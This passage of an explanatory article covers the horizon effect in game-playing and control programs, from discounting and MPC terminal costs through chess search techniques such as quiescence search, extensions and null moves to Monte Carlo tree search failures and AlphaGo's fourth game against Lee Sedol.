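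The number of rounds left also matters, because an agent that runs out of budget loses its future rewards. When the budget is low but many rounds remain, the assistant asks for more detail and safely builds up patience. When the budget is large enough, it gives the moderate answer. A small budget with few rounds left is the dangerous combination, because the agent then has almost nothing to lose.

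Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a similar gamble on five language models. A player has $1 and three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if the money runs out. Gold is worth nothing on average if the player must cover every loss. But a player with $1 can lose only $1, so the expected final sum is about $6.88 when starting with gold and $6.50 when starting with silver. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all chose gold when the prompt allowed them to reason at length. They chose silver when told to reason as little as possible, and also when the game lasted ten rounds. Two models without extended reasoning always chose silver. The test was an illustration, not statistical evidence, but the models in it needed to reason well to find the risky choice, which was correct under the stated rules.

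The assistant and the gambler both ignore the part of a loss that exceeds their budget, but neither postpones anything. Bankruptcy limits the losses they count, as the end of the window does for an agent that postpones a loss.

### Discounted losses can justify endless delay

An agent may also foresee a loss, count it and still pay to delay it, because its discount factor makes later losses smaller. A loss of L that arrives in t steps weighs γᵗL today. If the agent delays it by another k steps, it weighs γᵗ⁺ᵏL. Paying c now is worthwhile when c is less than the difference:

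c < γᵗ(1 − γᵏ)L

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 faces a loss of 100 that is 10 steps away and can delay it by another 100 steps. The discounted loss is 90.4 if the agent doesn't delay it and 33.1 if it does, so the agent will accept up to about 57 in other discounted losses to get the delay. With a discount factor of 0.999, that limit falls to about 9.

A hundred steps later, the loss is 10 steps away again and the agent faces the same choice. If it gives up 50 in reward for each delay, it will delay again, and keep doing so every 100 steps for as long as it can. The discounted total it gives up is 50/(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 79, which is less than the discounted loss of 90.4. The condition for delaying once is the same as the condition for delaying forever. Counted without discounting, the agent has given up 500 after ten delays to postpone a single loss of 100.

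The agent has predicted every payment, so its score never drops unexpectedly, and searching deeper would not change its choice. Its behavior looks like the chess program's spiral only from the outside. Whether the choice is sensible depends on what the discount factor represents. If money earns about 1% per step, paying 50 every 100 steps can be a fair price for keeping 100. If the designer picked 0.99 to make training more stable, the agent is wasting resources because of a technical setting.

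### Terminal costs and constraints in control

In receding-horizon control, engineers have a formal way to keep the undercount from rising above zero. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, describes the two standard tools. A terminal cost F(x) is the terminal value of the plan's last state, x. A terminal constraint admits only plans whose last state lies in a chosen set. To guarantee that the system settles where it should, every state x in that set must offer some action u that keeps the system inside the set and satisfies

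F(next state) ≤ F(x) − g(x, u)

where g is the cost of the step. In other words, F(x) must cover the next step and still leave enough to cover F at the state after it. Applying this over and over shows that F(x) is at least as large as the total cost of some way of carrying on for ever. It can overstate the best achievable future cost but never understate it. If a state leads to an unavoidable cost of 9 on the next step and nothing after that, F must be at least 9 there. A value of 5 would fail, because F would have to be −4 or lower at the following state, and costs in this setting are never negative.

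A controller that meets this condition cannot avoid counting a loss by postponing it past the cut-off. Grüne shows that, if the model is accurate, the controller's actual total cost never exceeds the cost its first plan predicted. In the horizon effect, by contrast, a chess program predicts that a piece is safe and then loses it.

This safety makes the controller more cautious. According to *On Piecewise Quadratic Terminal Costs for MPC* (2026), an ideal terminal cost bounds the true future cost as tightly as possible, which brings e close to zero from the safe side. Requiring every plan to end exactly at the target state makes the terminal cost easy to choose, since it can be zero, but it can raise the cost incurred because a short plan must reach the target in only a few steps. In a test reported in *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients*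 (2026), a controller planning six steps ahead incurred a cost of 48.2 when its plans had to end at a fixed point, and 15.7 when they only had to end within a set around it.

Some engineers therefore leave out terminal conditions and plan further ahead. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) uses this approach, partly because a terminal constraint usually shrinks the range of starting states the controller can handle. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) likewise seeks guarantees that don't require designing a terminal control law in advance.

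How far ahead a program needs to plan depends on how large future costs can be relative to the immediate cost. Suppose that, from any state, the best achievable cost over the whole plan is at most B times the cheapest possible cost of the next step. By Grüne's formula, if B is 2, planning five steps ahead keeps the total cost within about 7% of the optimum. If B is 5, the formula gives no guarantee for plans shorter than nine steps.

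A trapped queen violates this assumption. Until the capture, the program's loss at each step is 0, and no multiple of 0 equals the later loss of 9. The theory showing that a long enough horizon is safe in control therefore excludes such sudden losses by assumption. This fits Berliner's remark that one can construct examples of the horizon effect for any search depth.

Where the assumption is reasonable, a longer horizon and a good terminal condition can replace each other. In *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC*, Azzam, Schwenkel and colleagues (2026) simulated a campus energy system with a heat pump, a battery and a hot-water store over three days. They first calculated an efficient schedule for eight days at once. The controller then replanned every five minutes, with or without a penalty for ending its plan away from that schedule.

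Without the penalty, a controller that looked 20 minutes ahead spent 23.5% more than the schedule, and one that looked 72 hours ahead spent 0.09% more. With a strong enough penalty, the excess was between 0.4% and 1% at every horizon, even 20 minutes. The controller no longer needed to look far ahead because the eight-day calculation already covered the longer period. The conditions were favourable, though, because the controller had perfect forecasts and a model that exactly matched the simulated system.

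The hot-water store showed that an accurate terminal condition does not prevent every kind of delay. Each plan met the condition by scheduling a release of heat near its end, but each new plan moved the release later, so it never happened and the store filled up. Making the penalty stronger did not help, because an exact terminal value removes only the incentive to delay at a cost. Holding the heat cost almost nothing, so the repeated delay also did little economic damage.

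Replanning can also discard mistakes. Melhani, Grüne and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control*, simulated a controller that sets the level of social contact during an epidemic, using a model fitted to Italy in early 2021. The controller weighs economic losses against deaths and overcrowded hospitals. It has no terminal cost, so infections after a plan's last day don't count against the plan. As a result, plans of 30, 60, 90 and 120 days all ended with what the researchers call a "greedy exit", in which the economy reopens too early.

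Someone who followed such a plan to the end would reopen too soon. The controller made a new plan every day, so it kept postponing the premature reopening. Over 149 simulated days, the total cost varied by less than 0.15% between controllers that looked 7 days ahead and those that looked 70 days ahead. Melhani and colleagues point out that hospitals were already so full at the start that the danger was visible even in a one-week plan. A slowly growing outbreak might have been a harder test for the short plans.

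In both simulations, replanning discarded the end of the plan, removing a useful release of heat in one and a premature reopening in the other. Replanning doesn't protect a chess program from the horizon effect in this way, because the sacrifice is the first move of the plan and the program has already played it by the time it searches again.

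## How chess programs reduced the effect

Replanning could not protect a chess program, so programmers had to remove the undercount either by improving the estimate at the search horizon or by extending the search in the lines where a loss was most likely to lie just beyond it. Both methods used computing time that the program could otherwise have spent searching every line a little deeper.

### Playing out the captures

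Quiescence search replaces the static evaluation at the search horizon with a small search of its own. When the main search reaches its maximum depth, the program goes through three steps:

1. It calculates the static evaluation from the point of view of the player to move and treats this score as a floor. The player can decline every capture, so the position should be worth at least that much.
2. It tries each available capture and applies the same procedure to the resulting position, now from the opponent's point of view.
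3. It takes the highest of the floor and the capture scores, and passes that number back up the main tree.

The procedure ends because captures use up pieces. Suppose White's queen takes Black's queen on the last ply of the main search. It is now Black's move, and Black's floor is −9. Recapturing brings the score to 0, so the program backs up 0 instead of crediting White with a queen. Now suppose material is level and White's queen can take a defended pawn. The capture would win 1 point and lose 9. White's floor is 0, so the program rejects the capture. Without the floor, it would score the position as if White had to capture.

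This removes the undercount for material that is about to be exchanged, and *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) still describes it as a way to reduce the horizon effect.

The method fails when the threat is a quiet move, such as ...c4 in the trapped-bishop position. Black has no profitable capture, so the program keeps its static evaluation, which counts the bishop as safe.

The floor can also be too high. If a pawn attacks two of White's pieces at once, White can save only one of them, but the static score still counts both. Marsland names such forks, along with threats of checkmate, as the main weakness of quiescence searches.

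In a game from Berliner's thesis, a program that searched captures still missed a fork. The program, Jim Gillogly's TECH, searched every move to a fixed depth and then played out the captures. It had a knight on d5 and moved its bishop to b5, which let Black attack both pieces by moving a pawn to c6. TECH chose the same bishop move when it searched five plies, which was deep enough to include the fork. But its line ended with a queen check, which Black had to answer before taking either piece, so the capture search found no loss. In the game, TECH lost the knight for a pawn.

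The natural response is to include more kinds of moves in the quiescence search. Marsland would ideally include some checks and passed-pawn advances, but notes that programs often examined these only in endgames that required little computation. Unlike captures, quiet moves can go on indefinitely, so a quiescence search that admits them freely becomes another full search that also needs a cut-off.

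### Re-checking the best line

Greenblatt's 1967 program had a different safeguard. Whenever it found a new best line, it searched two plies further along that line to see whether the advantage lasted. The Northwestern University programs did the same. The check adds little computation because few of the lines in a search become the best one.

Searching two extra plies is enough to save the e-pawn in the bishop position. After 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3, those plies are 2...c4 3.Bxc4, and the capture search then adds Black's recapture. The program now scores 1.e5 at −3, for the lost e-pawn and the bishop exchanged for a pawn. Retreating the bishop at once scores −2, so the program chooses the retreat.

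Berliner called this a stop-gap and argued that "merely shifting the horizon" could not deal with the effect adequately. Searching two extra plies shows whether a one-move threat remains, but not whether a two-move threat does. The extra plies also leave room for another delaying move, such as the second of Black's four pawn sacrifices in Kaindl's position. In Berliner's view, programmers seldom noticed the limitation because their programs played at a level where two-move threats were rare.

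### One set of rules for the whole search

Berliner thought the horizon effect arose because programs evaluated features of a position while a player could still force them to change. He proposed that a program should search until every feature in its evaluation has settled, rather than stop at an arbitrary depth. If the evaluation penalises a bishop shut in by its own pawns, for example, the program should try to find out whether the bishop will stay shut in. He accepted that programs would run out of time in practice, but expected the remaining errors to be far smaller.

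His own program, CAPS-II, applied part of this idea. It dealt only with winning and losing material. It used the same rules for choosing moves throughout the search, so a threat could no longer pass from a stage where it was considered to one where it was not.

To make this practical, CAPS-II computed which pieces attacked or guarded which others, and searched only moves that seemed to serve a tactical purpose. These included attacks on pieces with few escape squares, such as ...c4 in the bishop position. When a line went badly, the program recorded how the loss happened and used that record to look for moves that could prevent it. It tried an average of 1.5 to 3 moves per position, compared with five or six in the leading programs, and regularly searched ten plies deep when they reached five.

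Berliner gave CAPS-II and TECH 200 problems from *Win at Chess*, a book of tactical puzzles, with five minutes of computing time for each. CAPS-II solved 47.25% and TECH slightly fewer. The totals conceal a large difference, which appears when the problems are grouped by the depth of the last non-capturing move in the solution. Leaving out four problems with partial credit, the results were:

| Depth of solution | Problems | Solved by TECH | Solved by CAPS-II |
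|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 plies | 87 | 82 | 55 |
| 5 plies | 28 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 plies or more | 81 | 0 | 24 |

TECH solved nearly every problem within its search depth and none beyond it. CAPS-II solved some much deeper problems but missed many shallow ones, often because its rules never proposed the key move. Selective search can therefore create an undercount of its own, because searching deeper won't recover a losing move that the rules leave out. A good tournament player did clearly better than either program on the same problems.

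CAPS-II was weak in complete games. It lost both of its games against TECH, despite taking about six minutes per move while TECH searched three plies in about 20 seconds. In the game with the fork, CAPS-II won the knight and reached a winning position, but then went after two pawns instead of finishing the game. Later it spent 45 minutes on a move that allowed checkmate in three. TECH overlooked the checkmate, but CAPS-II lost its queen on the next move. Berliner traced these blunders to specific faults in how the program proposed and ranked moves, some of which he had since partly repaired.

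CAPS-II still had a maximum depth. In one rook ending, White threatens to promote a pawn and Black can only give a series of checks. White wins by walking the king towards the black rook until the checks run out, which takes 13 plies. When Berliner limited the search to 7, 9 or 11 plies, CAPS-II failed to find the win. At 13 plies it chose the right first move, but relied on a faulty evaluation of the final position. It found the full solution only after he changed a rule that had been steering the king to the edge of the board.

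### Making delay use up less of the search

Other programmers kept the broad search and let it run deeper where play was forced. Marsland describes a simple version, in which the program adds one ply to a line's depth limit for every check in the line. A recapture extension does the same when a player recaptures on the square where the opponent has just captured.

Extensions counter the horizon effect by giving back some of the plies that delaying moves use up. Suppose a program needs to use up two plies to push the loss of its queen out of the search. Without extensions, one check and its reply are enough. If every check adds a ply, a check and its reply use up only one, so the program needs two checks. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) give an example in which a forcing move and its reply extend the search by 1.75 plies. At that rate, each check and reply use up a quarter of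 a ply, so the program needs eight checks and will often run out of them first.

Extending the search by two full plies for each forcing move and its reply would make such delays useless, since forcing moves would no longer bring the cut-off closer. But players can often keep making forcing moves for a very long time, so the search may in effect never end, which Campbell and colleagues call a search explosion.

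Extensions for checks and recaptures also do not cover other forcing moves. In the bishop position, 1.e5 gives no check, and 1...dxe5 is not a recapture because White has not captured anything. The pawn sacrifice therefore still uses up two plies.

### Singular extensions

Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu found a more general way to recognise forced moves, called singular extensions. They used it in ChipTest, the chess machine they built at Carnegie Mellon University, and in its successor, Deep Thought. A move is singular if it is much better than every alternative. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* page describes a test for this. After finding a promising move, the program searches the alternatives to a reduced depth and checks whether any scores within a set margin of it. If none does, the program searches the promising move more deeply.

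For example, if a move scores 0, the margin is 1 and all the alternatives score −3, the move is singular. The program only has to show that the alternatives score below −1, which takes less computation than finding their exact scores.

This would help in Kaindl's position. Each pawn that Black puts in the bishop's way also attacks the bishop, so capturing the pawn is much better for White than any other move. Without extensions, the four pawn sacrifices fill an eight-ply search. If the program searches one ply deeper for each capture by the bishop, it has four plies left after the last pawn is captured, enough to find the loss of the queen.

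The test uses only scores from the search, so unlike the rules in CAPS-II, it requires no knowledge of chess. ChipTest won the North American computer championship in 1987. Many people credited its speed, but Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) argued that singular extensions were the major factor. They had invented the technique themselves, however, and later tests by others were less favourable.

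Beal and Smith (1995) tested several extension rules, separately and in combination, on a fixed set of positions, and compared them by the number of positions searched. Singular extensions helped greatly when added to a fixed-depth search, but they made results worse when the search already used check extensions, recapture extensions and null moves, which let one side skip a turn. One likely reason is that the reply to a check or a capture is often the only good move, so the program runs extra searches to identify moves that the simpler rules have already extended.

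A developer of the program Crafty was similarly disappointed, reporting in a forum thread titled *Singular extensions* that almost six months of work on the full method had not made the program play any better. Versions that need less computation have lasted longer. Stockfish, now one of the strongest chess programs, adopted a restricted form in 2009 that applies the test only to a move that an earlier search recorded as best.

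These results measure a program's overall efficiency or strength, not how often an extension prevents a pointless sacrifice. An extension could prevent many such sacrifices and still weaken the program by taking too much time from the rest of the search.

Extensions considerably reduced the depth to which Deep Blue, which IBM built to play the world champion Garry Kasparov, could search every move. Campbell and colleagues estimated that the reduction was typically two plies, though Deep Blue still averaged 12.2 plies in three minutes. A single forcing move and reply is usually easy to search through, so Deep Blue added credit for each such pair and extended a line only when it had enough. It kept separate credit for the two players, because a line in which both were making forced moves could otherwise grow out of control. The designers had come to prefer searching some lines deeper than others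 after Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead in the lines that mattered.

The machine's software searched the upper part of the tree, and its special chips searched the last few plies. The two searches used different rules for extensions, and Campbell and colleagues note that this difference could itself lead to horizon effects, the same problem Berliner had found at the boundary between the regular search and the quiescence search.

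### Exposing threats by skipping a turn

A null move lets a player pass, which the rules of chess forbid. A program can use it to test what the opponent would do with two moves in a row. If the score falls sharply after the pass, the opponent has a threat, and the program can search that line further before relying on a static evaluation.

In the bishop position, one ply of the three-ply search is left after 1.e5 dxe5. If White passes, Black takes the bishop on a4 and the score drops, which shows that White has a piece in danger. The program can then search the line a few plies deeper, where it will find that 2.Bb3 doesn't help because of 2...c4. The pass exposes the danger even though 2...c4, the move that traps the bishop, is quiet.

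Marsland describes the null move as a favoured technique for assessing positions in which a lot is happening. Both the null move and the floor in a quiescence search rely on the assumption that passing is never better than the best legal move. This assumption fails in zugzwang, which is common in endgames and occurs when every legal move makes a player's position worse. In zugzwang, a pass makes the position look safer than it is. The null move also misses slow threats because the search after the pass has limited depth.

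Programs also use null moves to save time. The program supposes that a player passes, and if that player's position is still too good for the opponent to allow, it abandons the line without a full search. This leaves time to search deeper elsewhere, but the test is usually a few plies shallower than the search it replaces, so it can dismiss a line that contains a slow threat. Deep Blue's designers left out null-move pruning because they did not think the early research justified building it into their hardware.

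### Berliner's forecast

Berliner predicted that programs of this design could not reach master strength, largely because searching deeper took so much more computing. Every two extra plies multiplied the work by about 20. He also thought that a master had to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. By his figure, searching 14 plies instead of five would take roughly 700,000 times as much computing.

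Programs of this kind nevertheless reached master level within about ten years. According to *Chess and Informatics*, lecture slides from the University at Buffalo, Cray Blitz was the first to earn a master rating, in 1981. Belle, a machine with special chess hardware, won a $5,000 prize for earning a US master rating in 1983.

Belle had already beaten Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, in a play-off for the 1980 world computer championship. Marsland thought this was perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search could more than make up for an apparent lack of chess knowledge. Berliner also turned to fast hardware, and his machine Hitech beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker in 1988.

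Deep Thought defeated another grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in the same year. According to Anantharaman (1991), one version earned a rating of 2551, above the 2500 at which a player could reasonably hope to become a grandmaster. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) asked whether Kasparov would be next. Deep Blue beat him 3.5–2.5 in 1997.

The forecast was therefore wrong. The computation needed did grow exponentially with depth, but Berliner underestimated how much computing power programmers would be able to buy. CAPS-II examined about 4.5 positions a second, whereas Deep Blue averaged 126 million a second in its longer searches against Kasparov.

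His account of the horizon effect held up better. Deep Blue's designers gave up two plies of uniform depth to follow forced lines further, and they took seriously the danger at the boundary between two searches. In 1991, after Deep Thought's rating had passed 2500, Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect that all programs exhibited.

### What remains in current engines

Today's chess engines are so strong that their remaining errors rarely help a human opponent. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts Stockfish's rating at around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player in history. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, but *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) notes that it still uses traditional alpha-beta search.

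Stockfish's scores still depend on where the search stops. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examined Stockfish 17.1 on Chess960, a variant with 960 possible starting arrangements of the pieces behind the pawns. At depth 10, some of these positions appeared to give White a very large advantage. The highest scores had fallen to about +1.16 by depth 15, and the maximum was +0.81 by depth 30. None of the top three positions at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20. The large advantages were mostly artefacts of a shallow search, though the changing scores aren't evidence that the engine would give anything up to delay a loss.

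In endgames with very few pieces, programs can look up the exact result in a database instead of estimating it. People build the database by working backwards from the final positions. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The result is exact however many moves away the end of the game is, so the undercount is zero. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Deep Blue had a database of endings with five pieces and some with six, and much of the strength of the champion draughts program Chinook came from a database of endings with eight pieces.

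The number of possible positions grows too quickly for such databases to cover the whole game. In a long endgame with more pieces than they cover, the engine must still stop searching at some point and estimate the position's value.

Fortresses are particularly hard to evaluate. In a fortress, the weaker side has lost material but arranged its remaining pieces so that the opponent cannot make progress. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes one from a computer tournament. Stockfish scored it at +7 after examining 11 billion positions. Stockfish's score stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning probability of more than 99%, for over 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw.

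Searching a few plies deeper doesn't correct an engine's misjudgement of a fortress. When a program delays the loss of a queen, a deeper search eventually reaches the capture. In a fortress there is no such event to find, and the extra material is still on the board 20 or 40 plies later. The engine wrongly scores the position as winning because its evaluation doesn't recognise that the extra material is useless.

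*Diversifying AI* (2023), a DeepMind study, gives two artificial positions that show how much such a judgement can depend on material. In the first, Black has a queen, two rooks and a bishop against only a king and pawns, but a wall of pawns shuts in Black's queen and rooks, so the game is a draw. Stockfish scores this position correctly. The second position adds one black pawn and is still drawn, but Stockfish no longer scores it as a draw.

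Trapped pieces can also still cause trouble. In another tournament game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, trapped Stockfish's white rook on b3 with a quiet pawn move. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its score turned negative only several moves later, and it lost the game. The position resembles Berliner's trapped bishop, although Monroe and Chalmers do not report that Stockfish sacrificed anything to postpone the loss.

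## Game programs with learned evaluations

Early chess programmers wrote their evaluations by hand, whereas Leela learned its evaluation from the results of finished games. Learning from results seems to address the cause of the horizon effect, because a game's result reflects everything that happened after a position, including losses that came too late for a search to find. If players with a trapped bishop usually go on to lose, a program trained on their games should rate such positions lower even before the bishop is captured. Mackenzie, in *How AlphaZero Wins*, describes the horizon effect as a drawback of alpha-beta search and contrasts that method with AlphaZero's. But AlphaZero also has to stop searching at some point and estimate a position's value, so it avoids the effect only if that estimate misses little of what would happen later.

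### What a value network learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the two kinds of neural network AlphaGo used. One kind, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability. The first version learned from 30 million positions in human games and predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A second version improved by playing against earlier copies of itself.

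The value network predicts who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different complete game that the improved policy network had played against itself. When the researchers instead used many positions from each human game, the network memorised the results and predicted new games poorly.

These training games have no cut-off, so a late loss counts in full if it happens. But the network learns the results of games between two copies of the policy network, which may differ from the result of best play. If the players usually overlooked ...c4 in the trapped-bishop position, White would usually keep the bishop, and the network would learn that the bishop was safe. It could then underestimate the loss by as much as a formula that only counts pieces.

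### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo used its networks inside a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks much further along some lines than others. The program builds its tree gradually by repeating four steps:

1. **Selection:** Starting from the current position, it follows moves through the tree built so far. At each position it picks the move with the highest sum of average score and exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for moves it has tried less often.
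2. **Expansion:** When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. **Evaluation:** It estimates the new position's value. Older programs did this with a playout, in which they finished the game with random or nearly random moves and noted who won.
4. **Backup:** It includes the result in the average score of every move on the path.

In the most widely used version, called UCT, the selection score of a move is

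Q + c√(ln n / m)

where Q is the move's average score, n is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of times the program has tried the move, and c sets how much it explores. When the opponent is to move, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

AlphaGo's policy network guides the selection step. Each move gets a bonus proportional to P/(1 + m), where P is the probability that the network gives the move and m is the number of times the search has visited it. A move with a probability of 30% needs about 3,000 visits before its bonus falls to that of an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This saves much work when the network is right, but it can leave a strong but unusual move almost unexamined.

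Half of each AlphaGo evaluation comes from the value network and half from a fast playout. Silver and colleagues found that this equal mix won at least 95% of games against versions with other combinations. The playout continues to the end of the game, so that half has no search horizon. However, the policy that chose the playout's moves matched human experts only 24% of the time, so a playout can easily miss a loss that depends on accurate play.

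Averaging also changes how the program treats the opponent's replies. Suppose a move allows ten replies, one of which wins by force and is worth −1 to the program, while the other nine are worth +0.5. Minimax scores the move at −1. If the search has tried all ten equally often, the average is +0.35. If it has spent 90% of its visits on the winning reply, the average is −0.85. The average approaches the minimax value as the search continues, but this can take far longer than the program has for a move.

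### Short forced losses that the search misses

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) tests how badly averaging can fail in chess. It defines a level-k trap as a position, reached by a player's mistake, from which the opponent can force a win within k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before the mistake would find the trap.

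Such traps are common in chess, where capturing one piece, the king, can suddenly end the game. The researchers took 200 grandmaster games and stopped each at several points. After 47 plies, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or less in roughly 12% of the positions. The researchers expected such traps to be very rare in Go, where players usually win by gradually controlling more territory.

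They then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap, using one chess position for each trap level. A score of −1 means a certain loss, so the move into the trap should have scored close to −1:

| Trap level | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

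At levels 5 and 7, UCT could barely distinguish its best move from one that lost by force. To test whether it had not looked at the losing move often enough, the researchers started the search inside the trap and let it examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The score at level 3 soon fell to −1. At level 5 it stayed above −0.15, and at level 7 the search found the loss in only some runs.

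The search went deep enough to reach the traps. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its effort more than five plies ahead, and in the level-7 trap, nearly 95% more than seven plies ahead. It examined these distant positions without first establishing that the opponent could win sooner. Because the loss lies within the search, a missed trap is not a horizon effect in Berliner's sense. The search misses the trap because the average gives too little weight to the replies that cause the loss.

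A better evaluation didn't fix this. In a companion paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) replaced UCT's random playouts with GNU Chess's hand-written evaluation. With 1,000 iterations, the new version scored 96.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000. Yet even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same evaluation.

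Another of their experiments gives more reason to trust evaluations learned from finished games. They ranked the moves in a grandmaster position with an eight-ply search, then ranked them again by the results of games in which both players searched only two plies. The two rankings agreed closely. Random playouts and the GNU Chess evaluation matched the eight-ply search much less closely.

In one position, a two-ply search moved Black's king to a square that let White trap a rook with a pawn. Black could delay with a bishop check but would still have to give up queen and rook for White's queen. Having two-ply players play out the position revealed the danger. A value network trained on games between reasonably good players can therefore flag losses that a short search would miss.

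### When more search gives worse choices

In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) constructed games in which UCT gets worse rather than better when it has more time. Researchers first found this effect, called lookahead pathology, in minimax search in the 1980s.

In Nguyen and Ramanujan's games, every position is a win for one of the two players. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves that player losing. If the player to move is winning, one move chosen at random preserves the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0 every move preserves the win, and at 1 only one does. They used Stockfish to estimate this rate in real chess positions and found that it exceeded 0.9 in about 40–50% of their sample.

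Researchers generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT on them for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. UCT's evaluations imitated the spread of scores that Stockfish, without looking ahead, gives to won and lost chess positions. They then compared how often UCT chose a winning first move after a long search and after 10 iterations.

At a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse moves under every setting. At 0.9, the problem was clearest when positions had many moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

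The cause is easiest to see in a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. The formulas in the paper give the share of positions at each depth that are still wins for the first player:

| Plies ahead | After the right first move | After the wrong first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The right move has a clearly better average two plies ahead, but by eight plies the two averages are almost equal because both players have had many chances to make mistakes. A search that spreads its effort evenly keeps adding these deep positions to its averages, which hides the difference it found earlier.

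This happens even when every evaluation is perfect. The undercount is zero in that case, so the mistake is not a horizon effect, and a minimax search with the same evaluation would choose correctly after one ply. Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof for perfect evaluations requires an extreme amount of exploration. For a search of 100 positions, the exploration constant c must be at least about 330, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues had used 0.4 in chess. The experiments showed pathology at much lower values than the proof requires, but only in artificial games. It is not known whether it affects UCT in real games.

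### Threats that the opponent can simply answer

Go players also noticed that programs of this kind, when behind, often made threats that any competent opponent would answer. These moves gained nothing and sometimes lost points.

Averaging can make such a threat look attractive. Suppose a program has a 15% chance of winning if it plays normally. It could instead threaten to capture some stones. If the opponent answers correctly, the program's chance falls to 12%, and if the opponent ignores the threat, it rises to 90%. The search has to try the bad replies to find out that they are bad. If it spends 95% of its visits on the correct answer, the threat scores

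0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 90% = 15.9%

which is slightly better than playing normally. A program that is ahead has less reason to do this. If its chance is 70% with normal play, 67% after a correct answer and 97% if the opponent ignores the threat, the threat scores only 68.5%.

In *avoiding awful moves mcts*, the programmer dpoly (2017) describes an extreme version of the horizon effect in noughts and crosses. A simple Monte Carlo program failed to block an opponent who was about to complete a line, because other moves did better in random playouts. The playouts, in effect, modelled the opponent as playing at random.

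These programs also play to win, not to keep a loss small. A contributor to the forum thread *Playing computers finally good for your game?* explains that a program that is too far behind has to play wildly in case its opponent makes a mistake. In another thread, *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, macelee (2016) reports that the program Crazy Stone responded to small deficits with "insane moves" and lost by more than 100 points. By the program's own measure, a loss by one point counts the same as a loss by 100, so searching deeper would not give those points any value.

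A useless threat can still be a true horizon effect if it pushes a pending loss into a part of the tree that the program has barely searched. To check for this, look at the score the search gave, before the program moved, to the position after the opponent's correct reply. If that score was already 12%, the search had found that the threat gained nothing, and the threat looked worthwhile because the search also counted bad replies. If the score was 40% and later fell to 12% with no further mistake, it had left out a loss still to come.

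A score that drops after the predicted reply is a less reliable warning sign here than in chess. In the first case, the program's score also drops, from 15.9% to 12%, but only because the opponent's bad replies are no longer possible.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo only once, in the fourth game. Lee was White and seemed to be losing until move 78, when he placed a stone between Black's stones in the centre. According to NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when the value network's output was about 70%, and that the output "then dived on move 87".

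Google put the chance of someone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, later attributed such errors to "delusions". *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, in Communications of the ACM, describes these as persistent holes in the program's evaluation. Hsu (2020), citing an interview with Silver, writes that delusions appeared in roughly one game in five and that Silver had correctly predicted AlphaGo might lose a game because of them.

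Outside experts tried to explain this mistake. In *Mastering the Game of Go*, a lecture before the fifth game, the computer scientist Martin Müller pointed to a fight with many threats, none of which worked unless White combined them all. He suggested that the number of combinations might have overwhelmed the search. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon and Kirby argued that Black had a stronger reply on a neighbouring point. Another player there inferred from the 1 in 10,000 figure that AlphaGo had hardly examined move 78 before Lee played it, and so had little earlier analysis to reuse.

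That inference can explain a poor start to the search on move 79, but not why the high estimate lasted until move 87. By then Lee's move had been on the board for several turns, and AlphaGo had run a new search before each reply. The network was probably overrating the positions where the search stopped, as Silver's account suggests. Neither Hassabis nor Silver described AlphaGo's reply on move 79 as a sacrifice to delay a loss.

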